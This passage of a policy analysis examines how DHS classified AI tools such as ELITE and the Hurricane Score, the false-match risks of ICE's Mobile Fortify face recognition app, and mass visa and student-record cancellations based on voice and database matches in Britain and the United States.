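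DHS exempted ELITE, arguing that its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and that officers validate them before deciding on any action. But elsewhere in the same entry, DHS describes the outputs as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses". A lead is more than an address, because it suggests that officers might go there to find a particular person. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) cites reporting by the news site 404 Media that ICE agents use ELITE to map "potential deportation targets" in an area.

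DHS could answer that the map is ordinary software, since the memorandum applies only to the functions of a system that use AI. If AI only extracts the addresses, the department has to justify only that step. This is probably its best argument, but it doesn't remove the risk, because an address affects whose door officers knock on even if a person chose the target.

An officer who validates a lead by opening the warrant can see whether the model copied the address correctly, but not whether the person has since moved out. The family now living there may have no connection to that person. DHS does not state in the entry how often officers reject a lead, or what they check besides the source document.

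### The Hurricane Score

ICE built the Hurricane Score itself and began using it in February 2019. It applied to people in the Intensive Supervision Appearance Program, which monitors people outside detention while their immigration cases continue. The model used patterns in closed cases to estimate the probability that a participant would abscond. DHS's inventory entry, *Hurricane Score*, lists case management details and participants' actions as inputs, and sex and age as demographic variables. Hysen also mentioned the number of violations, the time spent in the program and whether the person had a travel document.

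The tool produced a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk. During periodic reviews, officers could use the score to help decide whether to tighten or relax a person's supervision or change the monitoring technology. ICE told officers to treat it as one input among many. Hysen nevertheless classed the tool as rights-impacting under the 2024 memorandum, because it was "one (of many) factors" that informed officers' decisions. DHS kept it in the equivalent high-impact category in January 2026.

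That classification led to at least one improvement. While checking whether the tool complied with the rules, Hysen's staff found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. They worked with ICE to compare the tool's scores with what participants had done, and reported that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. But Hysen published no accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the tool was for any group.

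The test also could not rule out a feedback loop that Mackler (2026) describes in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*. The model used a person's existing level of monitoring as an input, so people whom ICE already supervised closely were more likely to get a high score, which could justify even closer supervision. Violations may have added to this effect, since ICE is likely to detect more of them when it watches someone closely.

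DHS acknowledged in the inventory that a false positive could lead to stricter requirements, yet people with high scores could not appeal. In the appeals field, the department chose a standard answer that law, operational limits or government-wide guidance ruled appeals out. It marked a fail-safe as not applicable.

By July 2026, ICE had retired the Hurricane Score. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop she guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. Of the two tools, only ELITE, the exempt one, is still in use.

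### Whether human review should lower the classification

DHS explained most of the 46 exemptions by describing the AI as support for officers who make the decision. A footnote in the memorandum gives this argument some support. In it, OMB accepts that AI can be part of a decision process in one of the listed categories without its output being a principal basis for the decision. There is also a practical argument, because if every output an official consulted were high-impact, agencies would spend much of their testing effort on tools that can do little harm. European Union law makes a similar exception for AI that performs only preparatory tasks.

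Froude objects that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. Her main example is CBP's surveillance towers, which use AI to detect people near the border and alert agents. DHS exempted the towers because agents review the alerts before acting. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Hysen had also concluded in 2024 that the towers were exempt. He would have decided otherwise if the software had predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts had sent out agents without human review. He still told CBP to apply the safeguards because of public interest in the towers.

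Froude's argument about the towers is stronger than her general one. If any influence on an officer were enough, the word "principal" would have no effect, and even tools such as spell-checkers might qualify. The towers, however, select the few places that agents will look at, and nobody reviews the places where the software detected nothing. Froude's claim that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact is too broad, since DHS gave that rating to both the Hurricane Score and Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app.

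The text of the memorandum is less favourable to DHS than its exemptions suggest. OMB states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" of the decision. To rebut the presumption, an agency therefore has to show that the output carries little weight in what the officer does, not merely that the officer reviews it.

The definition also refers to "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, so a single decision can have several. An old removal order might be the reason ICE wants to arrest someone, while a lead from ELITE is the reason officers go to a particular house. Both could be principal bases for what the officers do there. The word "principal" still excludes minor considerations, but OMB sets no percentage or other measure for deciding which considerations are minor.

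The kind of output explains the department's different treatment of the two tools better than human review does, because officers reviewed the output of both. The Hurricane Score was a forecast about a person, while an address comes from a document that the officer can open. DHS therefore has a reasonable case for treating address extraction more lightly than the score, but the case weakens if officers rely on ELITE to decide whom to look for first.

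Evidence is missing on what officers do with the output. ICE could publish how many leads officers discard and how many arrests begin with a lead that officers would not otherwise have had. These figures are worth requesting because officers almost never overrode the RCA's recommendations to detain, although Hysen described the RCA, too, as one source among others in a decision that a supervisor reviews.

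### What DHS has published about compliance

Most of the public evidence comes from the department's own answers in the inventory. In December 2024, Hysen reported that 24 of the 29 deployed tools affecting rights or safety met the minimum requirements. OMB had given extensions of up to a year to the other five, and he had issued no waivers. FedScoop's reports on the 2026 inventories do not mention waivers.

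The January 2026 inventory showed that ICE was already using Mobile Fortify although it had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process. DHS filled in most of the missing information about its high-impact tools in July, three months after the deadline to comply or stop using them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit policy group, asked what had happened with those tools between April and July. DHS may have put the safeguards in place on time and recorded them late, or it may have kept using the tools without them.

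In July, ICE also moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt a tool from the safeguards, and deleted the answers about the reader's risk management. DHS had earlier reported that the reader became operational in September 2025. The same month, ICE disclosed that a high-impact translation tool had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as pre-deployment.

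According to Mackler, the DHS Inspector General found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI complied with the required practices, including documenting privacy and civil rights testing. She also cites internal records, released after a lawsuit, showing that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Hysen maintained that the December 2024 inventory included every use the rules covered.

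People affected by these tools cannot enforce the memorandum, because OMB wrote it to govern agencies, not to create rights for the public. Lawyers have turned to public records law instead. In August 2026, the legal organisation Just Futures Law was suing for records about ICE's AI systems, including ELITE.

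## Mobile Fortify: a face match treated as proof of immigration status

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and CBP officers use to identify people in the street by their faces. According to FedScoop, both agencies began using it in May 2025. DHS rates the app as high-impact, so OMB's safeguards apply. An officer can compare an address from ELITE with the warrant it came from, but a face match has no source document. To check a match, the officer can look at the stored photograph, take fingerprints or read the person's papers. The main dispute is whether officers have to do any of this before they act.

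### From a photograph to an immigration record

The officer photographs someone's face, and the app sends the image to CBP, whose software compares the face's template with those in a gallery, the set of stored photographs being searched. If a stored face scores above the threshold, the app displays the identity and immigration record linked to it. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide critical of the app, lists what officers may see, including a date of birth, nationality, possible citizenship status, a possible visa overstay and any deportation order.

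If the face search finds nothing, the officer can capture the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera and search the government's largest biometric database. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, an online record of federal immigration policies, takes this sequence from a DHS privacy document.

DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes Mobile Fortify's results as "possible matches". CBP operates the matching models, with NEC as its vendor, and ICE did not train, test or evaluate them. ICE's entry gives neither a threshold nor a false-match rate. Both matter because some face search systems always return the closest faces in the gallery, however weak the resemblance, even when the person's photograph is not in it.

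CBP built its matching systems mainly for borders and airports. They perform one-to-one checks and one-to-many searches, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. At a departure gate, CBP can limit the search to the passengers on one flight. An officer in the street has no passenger list, so the search must cover a far larger gallery.

### How false matches grow with the gallery

Let *N* be the number of photographs in the gallery and *f* the chance that a comparison between two different people counts as a match. The expected number of false matches in one search is *N* × *f*. The rates in the table are illustrative, not CBP's. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that a planned local police version of the app would search more than 250 million records, which is about the size of the largest gallery in the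 table.

| Photographs in the gallery | *f* = 1 in 1 million | *f* = 1 in 100 million | *f* = 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (one flight) | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 0.0000003 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 250 million | 250 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

A false match rate of one in a million, though excellent for a passport gate, is far too high for a search of 250 million photographs. Even at one in a billion, about 22% of searches would produce at least one false match if the comparisons were independent, and 100,000 searches would produce about 25,000 false matches.

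Most of those false matches would do no harm if the person's own photograph was also in the gallery, because it would normally score highest and the software could return it alone. The danger is greatest for people who are not in the gallery, since any match for them must be wrong. A citizen who was born in the United States and has never travelled abroad may well be absent from it. A poor photograph creates a similar risk for people who are in the gallery, because their own record may score too low to come first.

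In results published by 2020 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these algorithms, one leading algorithm failed to find 0.1% of people when it searched with good mugshots, but 9.3% when the people photographed were partly in shadow or looking away from the camera. An officer's photograph of a frightened or unwilling person at dawn is closer to the second kind of image. NIST also found in 2019 that many algorithms falsely matched some demographic groups 10 to 100 times as often as others. Algorithms have improved since then, and the best ones vary less between groups. Neither result measures how Mobile Fortify performs in the field.

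### The right person with the wrong record

A search can also find the right person but display an outdated record. The person may have become a citizen, won an appeal or received a new visa since an official last updated the file. If, for illustration, 95% of matches identified the right person and 95% of those people's records were current, the status on the screen would be right in only about 90% of cases.

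Fingerprints can show that the officer has the wrong person, but when the person is correctly identified, they lead back to the same outdated file. A naturalisation certificate or passport can correct that file, and a birth certificate can show that someone never belonged in the immigration system. An officer who takes fingerprints carefully but disregards these documents has verified the person's identity but not their immigration status.

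### The woman in Woodburn

On 30 October 2025, ICE officers in Woodburn, Oregon, followed a white van and arrested a woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A-. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the arrest based on Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's February 2026 opinion. The officers had looked up the van's licence plate and found that its registered owner was on a list of targets, but had not confirmed who was driving.

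An officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face in Mobile Fortify. The first search returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which draws on testimony from a CBP official, reports that both names were wrong. Judge Kasubhai observed that only fingerprinting could have made the officers certain.

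Officers had already detained M-J-M-A- when they scanned her, so the false matches did not cause her arrest. The officer doubted the app's result, and the officers should have realised from the failed searches that they did not know whom they were holding. Their doubt did not change what they did next, and ICE moved her to a detention centre in Tacoma, in another state, the same day. Her lawyers asked the federal court for her release that day, and ICE had let her go by 3 November.

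The officers were also under pressure to make arrests. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight a day. Another agent described the leads from ELITE, which ICE used to choose places to search, as generally "not accurate". ELITE's map marked people with an "immigration nexus", which according to the testimony could include immigrants who had since become citizens. A face search in a neighbourhood chosen this way is likely to find many people who have an immigration file but are in the country legally.

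### What happens to citizens

Mother Jones (2026) describes how officers surrounded the car of a driver named Abdullahi, a US citizen since 2016, and scanned his face with Mobile Fortify. Abdullahi believed that the officers were stalling him to collect more data. The article does not document a false match in his case.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, and other organisations cite a stronger example of a biometric error in a letter to DHS (EPIC, 2025). They refer to a US citizen whom ICE wrongly considered deportable "based on biometric confirmation of his identity". But the news report they cite appeared in April 2025, a month before ICE put Mobile Fortify into operation, so the case should not count as an error by the app. It shows that ICE had already made this kind of mistake with other systems.

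The app may also help some citizens. Just Futures Law mentions reports that the app identified one person to agents as a US citizen, which could help someone carrying no papers. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports a broader claim by agency officials that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times and detained fewer people with legal status as a result. That drop is plausible, but the officials gave no figures for it. ICE could test the claim by publishing how often a scan led to a release, how often officers rejected a match and how often fingerprints later proved a match wrong.

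A scan can have consequences even if the officer lets the person go. Just Futures Law reports that some people lost their fast-track airport screening shortly after ICE scanned them. In Maine, people who had observed immigration arrests have sued over the government's collection of data on them. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court records in that case show how ICE's records on a person can feed into CBP's border screening. A border official may then act on the record without knowing why ICE created it.

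### Whether a match is "definitive"

Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status and that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate". Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes Thompson's account.

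404 Media and Just Futures Law attribute the claim directly to ICE or its officials, but it comes from one congressman, Thompson, reporting what officials told him. It is not a published rule, and "may ignore" describes a permission, not an order. Thompson's account is specific, though, and his position gives him access to such briefings, so it deserves weight as evidence of how ICE officials understood the app in 2025.

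DHS gives a very different account. La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*, published in June 2026, quotes the department as saying that the results are advisory, that they are neither the sole nor the main basis for enforcement, and that officers must confirm them through established procedures and additional information. In La Nación's *El ICE y las nuevas formas de rastrear migrantes*, the department adds that officers can accept, reject or question a result. If the output is not a main basis for enforcement, DHS could have tried to exempt the app under OMB's principal-basis test, but it kept the high-impact rating.

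A September 2023 DHS directive prohibited officers from using face recognition as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement. In November 2025, EPIC and its allies asked the department to confirm that the directive was still in force. They also pointed out that CBP, which developed Mobile Fortify, checks federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match. Airport security officers do the same.

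ICE may have changed its position between Thompson's briefing and DHS's statement, or the officials may have described what officers did rather than what the policy required. DHS's wording is consistent with either explanation. An officer could confirm a match by looking up the same person in a second database, which might repeat the error in the first. In the statements La Nación reports, DHS does not say what an officer must do when someone produces a birth certificate.

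### Police rules on face matches

Many US police departments tell officers to treat a face match as an investigative lead, so they need other evidence before they arrest anyone. EPIC and its allies knew of no other US law enforcement agency whose policy allowed officers to treat a match as final. European Union law goes further in principle by requiring two people to verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but it allows exceptions for immigration.

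Police officers often break the rule that a face match is only a lead. *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation from January 2025 that EPIC cites, found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence against them, in most cases violating the department's own policy. The reporters counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count, because police forces rarely disclose how often they search and a suspect may never learn of a search.

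The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 shows how a second check can fail. Face recognition software had linked a poor image of a shoplifter to Williams's old driving licence photograph. A detective put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the shoplifter only on video picked Williams out. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, and the contractor probably did the same, so the line-up seemed to corroborate the match without adding much evidence. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people solely on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

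An ICE officer comparing a person with the photograph on the screen faces the same difficulty. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted about a fifth of the false matches that had passed the strictest threshold. Fingerprints are a better check because two people who look alike do not have similar fingerprints.

If ICE officers were allowed to use a face match only as a lead, the rule would therefore need to define independent evidence, and supervisors would have to check that officers had obtained it. Without such checks, officers with arrest targets to meet would have little reason to follow the rule more closely than the police did.

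### *Gonzalez v. ICE*

The central question in *Gonzalez v. ICE*, a class action in California, was whether a database record can justify holding someone. The case concerned detainers, ICE's requests that a local jail hold someone for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise go free. Gerardo Gonzalez was a US citizen born in California, but a booking record wrongly gave his birthplace as Mexico. He had never immigrated, so an ICE officer who searched the databases found no record of a lawful entry. The officer concluded that Gonzalez was deportable.

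In 2019, after a trial, a federal judge found the databases too unreliable to establish probable cause and barred ICE from issuing detainers based on database searches alone. Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*, a Greek news report, probably refers to this ruling when it states that federal courts have found some of the app's databases too inaccurate to support arrest warrants. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order in September 2020. It found errors in the judge's analysis of the databases' reliability and sent the question back to the lower court.

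The appeals court held that officers may base probable cause on database records, but that relying on records with known systemic errors can violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable seizures. It also held that people detained on a detainer are entitled to a prompt decision on probable cause by a neutral official. ICE later settled that part of the case and agreed to a neutral review process.

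The government's position is weaker in at least one respect for a face search in the street, which *Gonzalez* did not involve. A jail has normally taken a person's fingerprints by the time ICE issues a detainer, so the main doubt is about the record. With Mobile Fortify, the person's identity is also uncertain. A detainer also applies to someone already in jail, whereas an ICE officer in the street usually has to decide whether to make an arrest without a warrant. Federal law allows such an arrest only if the officer has reason to believe both that the person is in the country unlawfully and that they are likely to escape before officers can get a warrant. Even a correct match to an accurate record establishes only the first.

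### Privacy reviews and lawsuits

DHS privacy officers reviewed Mobile Fortify in May 2025 and found that it needed a privacy impact assessment, but decided that existing documents were sufficient. EPIC objects that one of those documents covers people under investigation or subject to removal, but officers can use the app on anyone they meet. People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that match nobody.

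Eight months after the launch, DHS's January 2026 inventory listed the app's pre-deployment testing, independent review and operator training as still in progress. CBP may have tested the underlying models for border use, but tests at a well-lit airport gate would not show how well they work with images from an officer's phone. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' summary of a bill by Thompson, *H.R. XXXX, the "Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act"*, describes the app as deployed while still in beta testing. The bill would restrict the app to ports of entry and require DHS to destroy citizens' images within 12 hours.

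Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026. They argued that the app went far beyond the biometric data collection Congress had authorised, and cited several citizens whom agents appeared to have photographed or scanned without consent. DHS denied that the app was unconstitutional.

Meanwhile, the government was extending face searches to local police. CBP offered an app called Mobile Identify to local forces that work with ICE, but withdrew it in December 2025. In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to a similar app. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some forces already had it.

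The local version returns a text message that either tells the police officer not to detain the person for ICE or gives a reference code for contacting the agency. An officer who receives only a code has no photograph or record to compare with the person and has to rely on someone at ICE who has the record but cannot see the person.

The Oregon case has produced the clearest limits on ICE's conduct so far. In February 2026, Judge Kasubhai prohibited warrantless immigration arrests in the state unless the arresting officer first assessed whether the person was likely to escape. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that he also required ICE to document such arrests and report on them every 30 days. The government argued that ICE's acting director had already told officers in a January memo to assess and document escape risk. The judge doubted that officers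 were following the memo, and the government appealed in April.

The judge certified the case as a class action in June and refused to suspend the proceedings in August. On 2 November 2026, he found that the defendants had "consistently failed to follow" his injunction, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The injunction concerns the risk of escape and does not regulate face recognition, so ICE could fully obey it and still treat a match as proof of someone's immigration status.

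## Matches that cancelled visas and student status in Britain and the United States

An officer using Mobile Fortify at least has the person in front of them. In two mass cancellations of student visas and records, officials worked from lists of matches, and many of the people listed learned of the match only after officials had acted on it. From 2014, Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, acted on matches between voices, and people still dispute their accuracy. In spring 2025, the US government matched the names of foreign students to a criminal-records database. Most of the matches it acted on probably identified the right person, but many of those people had done nothing that affected their right to study.

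### How ETS searched for stand-ins

From April 2011, most applicants for a British student visa had to pass an approved English test. One approved test was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), run by the US non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS). In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed organised fraud at two test centres. Stand-ins took the speaking test for the candidates, and invigilators read out the answers to the multiple-choice papers. The Home Office asked ETS to review every TOEIC test taken for immigration purposes since 2011.

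The fullest account of what followed is *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice in tests taken under different names, a sign that one person had sat the test for several candidates. The software did not compare either recording with a verified sample of the candidate's own voice, so a match showed only that two recordings sounded alike.

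The software flagged 58,464 of the 66,471 tests taken worldwide, or 88%. Two trained listeners in the United States then checked each match independently. They could use many more features of speech than the software, which measured only the resonances of the vocal tract. They confirmed 58% of the matches and had at least some doubt about the other 42%. ETS then looked at the overall pattern in each test centre and changed some results, but the Home Office could not tell the auditors how many. The UK tests ended up in three groups.

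| ETS's classification | UK tests | Share | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | 58% | The Home Office cancelled the person's visa, refused any pending application and allowed no retake |
| Questionable | 22,476 | 39% | The person kept their visa but needed a new test and an interview to extend it |
| Cleared | 2,222 | 4% | ETS accepted the result |

The listeners clearly used their own judgement, since they rejected more than two in five of the software's matches. But their doubts seldom cleared anyone. ETS cleared so few tests that most of those the listeners doubted must have been classed as questionable. A test could also be classed as questionable simply because its centre had many invalid results. At three Manchester colleges controlled by a criminal group, ETS classed 1,052 of 2,039 tests as invalid and the other 987 as questionable, so any honest candidate there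 remained under suspicion.

### How many honest candidates the checks caught

ETS had never used voice recognition on TOEIC before, and it ran no pilot and had no control group. It could, for example, have mixed in recordings of candidates known to be honest and counted how many its staff wrongly matched. Nineteen employees with experience of voice checks started the work, and about 70 others joined after a training event, each with an experienced colleague to help. Training people does not show how accurate they are. In a separate study of voice comparison, Hughes and Llamas found that listeners' error rates ranged from 0% to 100% and performance varied with the speakers' regional accents.

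Two experts later tried to estimate the error rate. The National Union of Students commissioned the first, whose 2015 report suggested that ETS might have wrongly classed up to 2,000 people as cheats. He assumed that software of this kind miscategorises between 1% and 20% of recordings and that human checks are wrong up to 30% of the time. The Home Office commissioned the second in 2016, and he put the share of innocent people well below 1%. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and neither could listen to many recordings.

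The Home Office's expert started from a pilot on another ETS test, in which the software had an error rate of 2%. He reasoned that the listeners must have reduced this a great deal, because they rejected 42% of the matches. That conclusion depends on which matches they rejected. Suppose that 2% of the software's matches were wrong, and let *c* be the share of those wrong matches that the listeners rejected. They kept 58% of all matches, so the share of wrong ones among those they kept was

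0.02(1 − *c*) / 0.58.

If the listeners had rejected right and wrong matches at the same rate, *c* would be 42% and the result would still be 2%. To bring it below 1%, they had to reject more than 71% of the wrong matches. They may well have done so, since they applied strict criteria and rejected any match they doubted, but nobody tested whether they did. The high rejection rate also casts doubt on the pilot figure. Either nearly all the matches the listeners rejected were correct, or more than 2% of the software's matches were wrong and it did worse on TOEIC than in the pilot.

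The test marks are stronger evidence of mass fraud. Of the people with invalid results, 92% had marks typical of fluent speakers, and about half had marks typical of highly fluent speakers. The people ETS cleared had a spread of marks similar to that on other companies' tests. Home Office criminal investigations also led to 25 convictions for organising the fraud.

The National Audit Office found anomalies that the Home Office had not investigated. A hundred invalid speaking tests had marks too low for a student visa, although a paid stand-in would be expected to score higher. The Home Office suggested that some visas required only a low mark. ETS cleared only 93 people with the highest marks. A similar test had a cluster of highly fluent candidates at the top, so some honest candidates with excellent English may have come under suspicion. The auditors concluded that cheating was widespread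 but its exact scale was hard to determine.

### From the list to removal

Five civil servants, none with expertise in voice recognition, visited ETS in June 2014 and listened to a few recordings. For two years, the Home Office cancelled visas based on ETS's classifications without asking an independent expert whether the method worked.

Officials also had to find each candidate on ETS's list in their own records. By February 2016, they had found 51,000 possible matches. Further casework reduced these to about 42,000, of which officials confirmed only about 16,000. Some students first heard of the accusation from their college. Garden Court Chambers' *Successful TOEIC appellants to be granted 2.5 years Leave to Remain* (2020) describes a student, MM, whose university expelled him in 2014 after the Home Office accused him of cheating, which he denied. The Home Office then cut short his visa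 because he no longer had a university to sponsor him. In December 2016, the courts found that cancelling visas through colleges in this way had deprived people of their statutory right of appeal.

By the end of March 2019, at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable results had left the country. The Home Office had forcibly removed 2,468 of them and refused 391 re-entry at the border, while 7,206 had left voluntarily. Some may have left for reasons unrelated to the test. But the figures cover only people whose identity the Home Office had confirmed, so the real total is probably higher.

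### Appeals and *DK and RK*

Many of those accused could not appeal from inside the UK. The Immigration Act 2014 removed students' right of appeal against refusals of permission to stay, and some people under the earlier rules could appeal only after leaving. The Court of Appeal considered appeals from abroad adequate in July 2015, but in December 2017 the courts decided that they were not, because a person accused of cheating must be able to give evidence orally for the hearing to be fair. By then, thousands had left the UK. Campaigners told the auditors that students typically spent more than £40,000 fighting their cases.

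Tribunals had dealt with about 12,500 appeals by March 2019. People with flagged tests won 40% of the appeals that went to a hearing, and those with invalid results won 44%. These figures do not measure how often the voice checks were wrong, since most appeals were on human rights grounds and many people won because they had a British partner or child. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost, up to September 2016. In 17% of those, the person showed that they had taken the test legitimately, and in another 57% the tribunal found that cheating had not been proven. None of these figures include people who left without appealing.

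Judges' views of the evidence shifted. In March 2016, in *SM and Qadir*, the Upper Tribunal criticised the Home Office's witnesses for knowing too little about voice recognition. It found the general evidence just strong enough to require an answer from the two students, and accepted their accounts. In January 2017, the Home Office conceded in another case that neither its expert's report nor ETS's classification could prove by itself that someone had cheated.

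The Home Office won a much firmer endorsement in *DK and RK* (2022). The Upper Tribunal held that the evidence, as the Home Office then presented it, was "amply sufficient" to discharge the burden of proof, so anyone whose test ETS had attributed to a stand-in had to respond to it. But the tribunal held that the Home Office still bore the burden of proving dishonesty throughout, on the balance of probabilities. A student with a convincing account could therefore still win, though one who offered no answer would normally lose. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*, ministers cited the ruling as a reason against any major change.

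*DK and RK* can be reconciled with the worries about wrong matches, because the balance of probabilities requires only that cheating be more likely than not. If a fifth of the invalid results were wrong, a typical match would still be 80% likely to be right, which is enough to call for an answer, but about 6,700 innocent people would be on the list. At the error rate the Home Office's expert favoured, there would be fewer than 340. A tribunal can reasonably treat a match as strong evidence in each case without knowing which figure is closer to the truth.

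A later tribunal may give too little weight to the individual's evidence. In August 2016, a judge had already observed that good English does not show that someone sat their own test, because fluent people may also cheat from fear of failing, lack of time or contempt for the visa system. The reasoning is sound, but it means an innocent person cannot rely on one of the few things they can easily demonstrate. The Home Office later relied on *DK and RK* in the Upper Tribunal to challenge a judge's finding that ETS had mixed up the voice recordings in one man's case.

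### The US search of 1.3 million names

DHS keeps records of foreign students in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS). According to the court opinion in *Doe v. Noem*, schools use it to report on students' studies and to issue the form students need for admission to the country. In spring 2025, ICE terminated thousands of these records. The public learned how ICE had chosen them mainly through the lawsuit of one student, Akshar Patel, in which Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior ICE official. His testimony is in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025).

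On instructions from DHS leadership, Watson's staff ran the names of just under 1.3 million foreign students in batches through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a national database of police records. Between 10 and 20 federal employees worked on the search for two to three weeks, with help from contractors. They called it the Student Criminal Alien Initiative, though nobody had set it out in writing. The search produced more than 16,000 hits, about 1.2% of the names. After further checks, ICE referred just over 6,400 people to the State Department, which issues and revokes visas.

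A hit did not mean that the student had committed a crime. Watson agreed that the database includes people who were arrested but never charged, people whose charges were dismissed, and missing persons. Patel's hit came from a reckless driving citation for speeding in Texas, and the file that ICE gave the court was marked "case dismissed". He had told the government about the citation at least twice in earlier immigration applications without losing his status.

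### Fifteen minutes for 735 students

The emails about Patel's batch show how quickly the two departments worked.

| Time | What officials did |
|---|---|
| 1 April, 4:58 pm | Watson sent the State Department 735 names for review |
| 2 April, 3:35 pm | The State Department returned two lists, one of students with valid visas and one of students without |
| 2 April, 3:50 pm | A DHS official ordered the termination of every student's record |

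The State Department had the names for less than 23 hours, so one official working nonstop would have had under two minutes for each student. The DHS official who gave the final order took 15 minutes, or just over a second per name. The State Department had asked DHS to terminate only the records of students without a valid visa, and had asked how DHS wanted it to prioritise revoking the other students' visas. The DHS official ordered the termination of both groups' records.

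The work before the referral was slower. If all 20 employees had spent three weeks reviewing the 16,000 hits full-time, they would have had about nine minutes for each. Ten employees working full-time for two weeks would have had about three. Three minutes is long enough to check whether two records belong to the same person, and the staff seem to have done this well. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics, attributes the fall from 16,000 hits to 6,400 to the removal of false matches. A later quality check found 23 more false matches. If all 23 were among the 6,400 referrals, fewer than one in 250 referrals named the wrong person.

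It is much less clear that anyone considered whether a correctly matched record was serious enough to act on. Watson testified that his staff had reviewed hits case by case and sorted them by the charge and its outcome. A CNN report carried by KION, a US broadcaster, described the identity check as the only individual review. Watson's account may be accurate, because sorting cases by outcome is a kind of review. But a dismissed speeding case passed it, and the State Department sent back every name it received. AIP finds it unclear whether the review protected any students. Unlike the TOEIC listeners, who could reject a match, the US staff had no evident rule for deciding that a correct match was too minor to act on.

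### What a terminated record meant

The government's lawyer told Judge Reyes that Patel had been lawfully in the country all along, and that terminating a record did not end a student's legal status. Watson described a termination as a "red flag" that prompted the school to check whether the student was following the rules. The judge pointed out that ICE could have written to the universities instead.

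The record itself gave a very different impression, because officials had chosen a reason that began "failure to maintain status". The lawyer accepted that this was not the right description. He guessed that someone had picked it because it was the only option with a box for details of the hit. According to the government's website, a student whose record ends for a violation has no grace period and must apply for reinstatement or leave immediately. Some schools barred students from classes, and Patel could attend his only because the judge had issued a temporary order. He was weeks from graduating and had applied for permission to work in the country after his degree.

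By the end of April, there were about 60 lawsuits. On 25 April, after students had won temporary orders in many courts, government lawyers announced that ICE would reactivate the records. ICE issued new guidance the next day. The guidance did not list a database hit as a reason for termination, but it left ICE's general discretion in place. It also allowed ICE to terminate a record once the State Department had revoked the student's visa with immediate effect. Judge Reyes said from the bench, but did not formally rule, that everyone could agree the original process was arbitrary and capricious, the legal standard for unlawful agency decisions. She asked both sides to agree on terms that would protect Patel.

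### Whether students could examine the match

Patel knew about the citation and knew that the case had been dismissed, so he could have explained the match in a sentence if anyone had asked him. His lawyer, who represented about 125 students, told the court that none of them had received notice beforehand. Sending each student a letter and allowing a week to reply would probably have prevented many of the terminations, with little burden on the government.

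To contest a voice match, a TOEIC candidate needed to hear the recording and find out where it came from. ETS at first released no recordings, and it told one student that it had destroyed the student's exam data after two years. Later it gave people short audio clips on request, but refused to supply the files in other formats. Bindmans, a law firm representing many of the students, complained that the clips came without the original data on when and where the test centre had made them.

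Some students who obtained their clips heard somebody else's voice. This could happen because a stand-in had taken the test, or because the test centre or ETS had filed the wrong recording under an innocent student's name. More careful listening cannot distinguish between the two, because the voice comparison may be correct in both cases. Only records from the day of the test could do so, and criminals ran some of the centres that had kept them. In July 2016, experts for both sides agreed that they could not be completely confident in ETS's data without the original time, date and location stamps.

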